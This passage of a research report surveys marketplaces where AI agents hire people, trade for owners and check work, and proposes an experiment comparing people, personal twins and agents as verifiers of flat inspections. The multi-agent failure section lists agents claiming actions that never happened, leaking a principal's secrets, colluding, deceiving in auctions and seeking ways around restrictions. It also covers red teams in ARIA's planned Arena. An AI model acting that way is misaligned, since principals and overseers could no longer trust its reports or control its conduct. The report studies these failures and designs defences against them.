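| Who is hiring | AI agents can hire people | 99 of the 303 postings came through channels meant for software, though people may have controlled some of them |
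| Payment | The requester approves the work and releases the money from escrow | One researcher did a task as a test and received nothing |

Requesters had filled very few of the places. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8 per cent in a table, but elsewhere they seem to count 295 filled places, which would make it 2.4 per cent. They also give two totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953. Work was clearly scarce whichever figures are right, but the exact rates are unreliable.

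For the test, one of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that escrow can't protect people who do the work before the requester hires them. An inspector who sent sample damp readings with his application would run the same risk.

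Some requesters seem to collect results without any human review. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven postings in which one automated system asked people to phone an organisation and submit the answers to a web address where software could read them. The system could then act on a wrong answer that nobody had checked.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined what proof workers have to provide. He collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 779 that advertised an actual task, 58 per cent asked for a written account, 37 per cent for photographs, 31 per cent for proof of identity and 11 per cent for proof of location. About a fifth required work, availability or evidence on several occasions. Workers can't tell these demands from the advertised price,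 so an inspector might accept a fee of 50 before learning that he has to show his face on film in every room.

Seventy-five per cent of listings labelled as coming from agents or bots involved physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this as a hypothesis, because the 72 agent listings appeared under only 20 names and he chose the comparison after seeing the data.

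Neither study covered the proof that workers submitted, so it remains unknown how often requesters on the site accept false proof or refuse honest work. To measure this, someone would have to visit a sample of the places and check whether the worker had done the job.

### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold their owners' belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they would sell, what they wanted and how to bargain. Each interview became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

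These agents resembled personal twins with authority to spend money, although Anthropic did not test how well they reproduced their owners' judgement. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The purchase suited his taste but not his needs, and the buyer's twin could make a similar mistake with a flat.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. This let Anthropic compare the prices that different models got for the same item. On average, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively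 had no statistically significant effect.

People represented by Haiku did not notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The participants were colleagues trading small items, and people might look harder at a larger purchase. But the result is a reason not to use a principal's satisfaction as ground truth, since the buyer could be pleased with her agent and still have overpaid for the flat.

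*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by simulating the customers too. In its market, built at Microsoft, assistant agents represent customers and service agents represent businesses such as restaurants and contractors. An assistant doesn't know at first which businesses can meet a request or what they charge, and a service agent doesn't know the customer's budget. Agents can search, send and collect messages, propose orders and pay through a central server. The researchers invented the customers' wishes and the businesses' prices, so they can compare the agents' purchases with the best ones available.

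Leading models came close to the best possible result when the search tool worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may have less of this bias. A reporting agent with the same bias would hire whichever inspector answered first. The marketplace could prevent that by holding all bids until a deadline.

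A purchase in this simulation ends with payment. None of the five actions lets an agent confirm that the goods arrived or ask for its money back, although the design leaves room to add refunds and reviews. The simulation can therefore test how well agents choose, but not how well they verify what they bought.

### Agents with secrets and separate principals

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that need one another's help but work for different people or organisations. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents, auctions and contract negotiations. Each agent had a private workspace with its own files, tools and instructions. It could find the others in a directory and message them, but couldn't open their files. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude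 Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

The researchers decided which agent would hold each document and logged the agents' actions, so they could compare an agent's claims with what it had done. They scored the finished work separately from each agent's conduct towards its principal. From the records, they listed twenty ways such systems fail.

| Area | Failures |
|---|---|
| Finding and using other agents | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; contacting it only when the task names what it holds; overlooking one's own abilities; failing to use a reply; changing the limits of a task when passing it on |
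| Keeping records consistent | Asking an agent about material it doesn't hold; submitting work before a reply arrives; calling a document unavailable without asking its holder; filing records that contradict the other party's; losing the link between an action and its authorisation |
| Verification | Never rechecking another agent's claim; treating a report of evidence as the evidence itself; noticing a contradiction without acting on it; missing a contradiction in one's own records |
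| Conduct | Claiming an action that never happened; revealing a principal's private information; following a private instruction against the evidence; colluding; looking for ways around restrictions; acting on an approval outside its valid dates |

In one task, a team of agents had to find out who had won the 2026 World Cup, and only one of them could reach the web. After its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, that agent told the others it had no access, and the team failed. The agent had overlooked that it could fetch the page with a typed command, as another agent did in a different run.

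In an escrow dispute over $428, the platform's agent noticed a contradiction but did not act on it properly. The buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address, while the seller's agent claimed that it had arrived and that the postcode matched the order. The platform's agent saw that the two had given different tracking numbers, but it accepted the claim about the postcode, even though the seller's own record showed a different postcode. It kept the money on hold when it should have issued a refund.

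An agent can also behave badly without it showing in the result. In one dispute over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct. Similarly, if the buyer's agent told the seller the most she would pay while arranging the inspection, the disclosure would not show in a perfect inspection report.

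Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. Such checks happened only where the environment required them, as when a program compared two results and rejected a mismatch. AI tools did much of the tagging and may have missed some cases. The researchers make no claims about how common each failure is, partly because they ran each model with different surrounding software. The safest response is to make rechecking compulsory. If the specification requires a second damp measurement before payment, the check doesn't depend on the reporting agent thinking of it.

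Rules can also protect people from undetected dishonest agents. In one sealed-bid auction, the sale always went to the highest authorised bid, so deceptive bidders lost to honest ones even though no participant had exposed them.

### The Scaling Trust Arena

ARIA, the British funding agency, plans to test agents with real goods and machines. Its Scaling Trust Arena will be a physical site in the United Kingdom where agents run small organisations that trade, handle payments and control machinery. Teams can enter an organisation and try to make it succeed, or join as red teams and win rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA is building the site with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

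ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027. It says an initial specification is available and invites comments on it. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March to find a company to build the Arena, describes an earlier version of the rules, and the details may have changed since.

Under the March plan, each agent receives a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on revealing certain data. It gets one score for completing the task and another for obeying the policies. A single score could mislead, since an agent that refused to communicate would never leak anything but would be useless. Red teams try only to make other agents break their policies. ARIA proposed £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season, and intended to release the results and transcripts eventually.

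The organisers write the policies, so they can plant a secret and search the messages for it. Physical work is harder to judge, because when an agent reports that its machine made a part to the right size, somebody or something independent has to measure the part. As of March, ARIA planned to launch a digital Arena first and add trusted sensors and robots later. The move to a physical site makes it more urgent to decide who will certify such work.

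### A design for all three kinds of participant

The environments differ most in who approves the work and how anyone could find out whether the approval was right.

| Environment | Participants | Who approves the work | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RentAHuman | People and agents hiring people | The requester | None that outsiders can see |
| Project Deal | Agents acting for real people | The agents accept deals, and people exchange the goods | Prices of the same item in parallel markets; owners' rankings |
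| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated customers and businesses, each with an agent | Nobody, after payment | Invented wishes and prices |
| Agents with private information | Agents with separate principals | Other agents or fixed rules, depending on the scenario | Known documents and logs of actions |
| Scaling Trust Arena (planned) | Agents running organisations, and red teams | To be confirmed for physical work | Known security policies, under the March plan |

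Few of these environments combine reliable ground truth with real physical work. An environment for people, personal twins and agents would need both, and the flat inspection could provide them on a small scale. The organisers would choose flats they can examine thoroughly and give each participant narrow permissions.

| Participant | May see | May change | May certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | The specification and the flat | His own readings and photographs | That he made the visit |
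| Reporting agent | The specification and the inspector's file | The draft report | That the report matches the file |
| Verifier | The specification, the file and the report | Only its own verdict | Whether the report meets the specification |
| Organisers | Everything, including the list of faults | Who fills each role | The correct verdict |

Software should enforce these limits, since TeamBench's agents often strayed from their roles when only written instructions held them back.

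Two surveyors would examine each flat separately to establish ground truth, and a third would settle any disagreement. The organisers would store the resulting list of faults where no participant could access it. Publishing a hash of the list before the experiment would let them prove later that they hadn't altered it to suit the results.

They would also plant faults at different points, for example by disconnecting an extractor fan in the flat, swapping a photograph in the inspector's file, or deleting a damp reading from the report. A verifier that sees only documents can't discover a disconnected fan if the inspector never tested it, so counting that miss against the verifier would be unfair. The organisers should report false acceptances separately for each point where a fault can enter. They should also separate results for planted faults from those for natural ones, which may be harder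 to spot.

### Changing the mix

The main variable would be the population mix, meaning the share of the work that goes to people, twins and agents. The organisers would first measure each kind of verifier alone. If mixing them had no effect, the overall false acceptance rate would be

expected rate = hₚ × aₚ + hₜ × aₜ + hₐ × aₐ,

where h is the share of reports that each kind checks, a is its false acceptance rate when it works alone, and the subscripts stand for people, twins and agents.

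In an invented example, people accept 30 per cent of faulty reports, twins 60 per cent and agents 50 per cent. If each kind checks a third of the reports, the expected acceptance rate for faulty reports is about 47 per cent. A measured rate of 55 per cent would mean that mixing the verifiers had made verification worse. Inspectors might have learned which verifiers were lenient and sent them their worst reports, or people might have started copying the agents' verdicts. Testing verifiers one at a time could not reveal either effect.

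The organisers also need to measure cost. A simple way is to divide the total cost of producing and checking all the reports by the number of sound reports that verifiers accept. The table again uses invented figures. It assumes that 20 of 100 reports are faulty and that each report costs 60 to produce. It also assumes that people and agents reject 5 per cent of sound reports and that twins reject 10 per cent. The last column adds a loss of 500 to the total cost for every faulty report that verifiers accept.

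| Verifier | Cost of one check | Faulty reports accepted | Sound reports accepted | Cost per correct accepted report | Same, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 6 | 76 | 105 | 145 |
| Twin | 1 | 12 | 72 | 85 | 168 |
| Agent | 2 | 10 | 76 | 82 | 147 |
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 80 | 75 | 200 |

When losses from faulty reports are counted, not checking is the worst option, and the person does slightly better than the agent. The simple measure ignores the faulty reports that get through, so it makes not checking look best. The person and the agent do equally well when a faulty report costs the buyer 450. The organisers should therefore publish the error rates and costs separately, so that others can use their own figure for the loss.

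### Swapping the verifier

None of the environments above compares a person, a personal twin and an agent as verifiers of the same work. TeamBench used both people and agents as verifiers, but it had no twins, and the people mostly worked on different tasks from the agents.

A direct comparison could use 20 people who are looking for a flat. Each would give an interview about past homes, and the organisers would build a twin from it. Each person would then judge ten inspection reports on different flats, half of which contain a known factual error. The person's twin and an agent with a short list of the person's stated preferences would judge the same ten reports. The twin and the agent should run on the same model, so that any difference between them comes from the personal information each was given. All three would get the same evidence and the same form, and none would see another's verdict.

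The form would include separate questions on whether the report meets its specification and whether the buyer would accept the kitchen. The surveyors' list gives the correct answer to the first, factual question. The correct answer to the second is what the buyer decides after visiting the flat, since she too may misjudge a room from photographs. To save time, she would visit only a sample of her ten flats.

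The results would show whether the twin should answer only questions of taste. They would also show, as in the test that Xu and colleagues propose, whether the twin predicts the buyer's views better than an agent with a short list does. If buyers caught more faults in their first three reports than in their last three, fatigue would be part of the explanation, and a marketplace could limit how many reports it sends each person.

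The same data would show how far the verifiers' mistakes overlap. If the buyers missed 30 of the 100 faulty reports and the agent missed 28 of the same 30, requiring both approvals would catch only two more faulty reports than the buyers would alone. The organisers could calculate this for every pair of verifiers without running another experiment.

With 100 faulty reports, a false acceptance rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The margin would probably be wider for the people, because each buyer gives several verdicts and some buyers are more careful than others. A pilot with 20 faulty reports would have a margin of about 22 points, so it could detect only very large differences. The organisers should record timeouts and unfinished reviews as a separate outcome instead of counting them as refusals.

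The experiment would still differ from a real purchase. People who know researchers are watching may check more carefully than a buyer who has thirty approval requests and is busy with other work. The organisers could test this by giving half the buyers a realistic stream of other requests during the same session. They should also tell the inspectors beforehand what proof they must provide, and pay them even when a verifier wrongly rejects their work.
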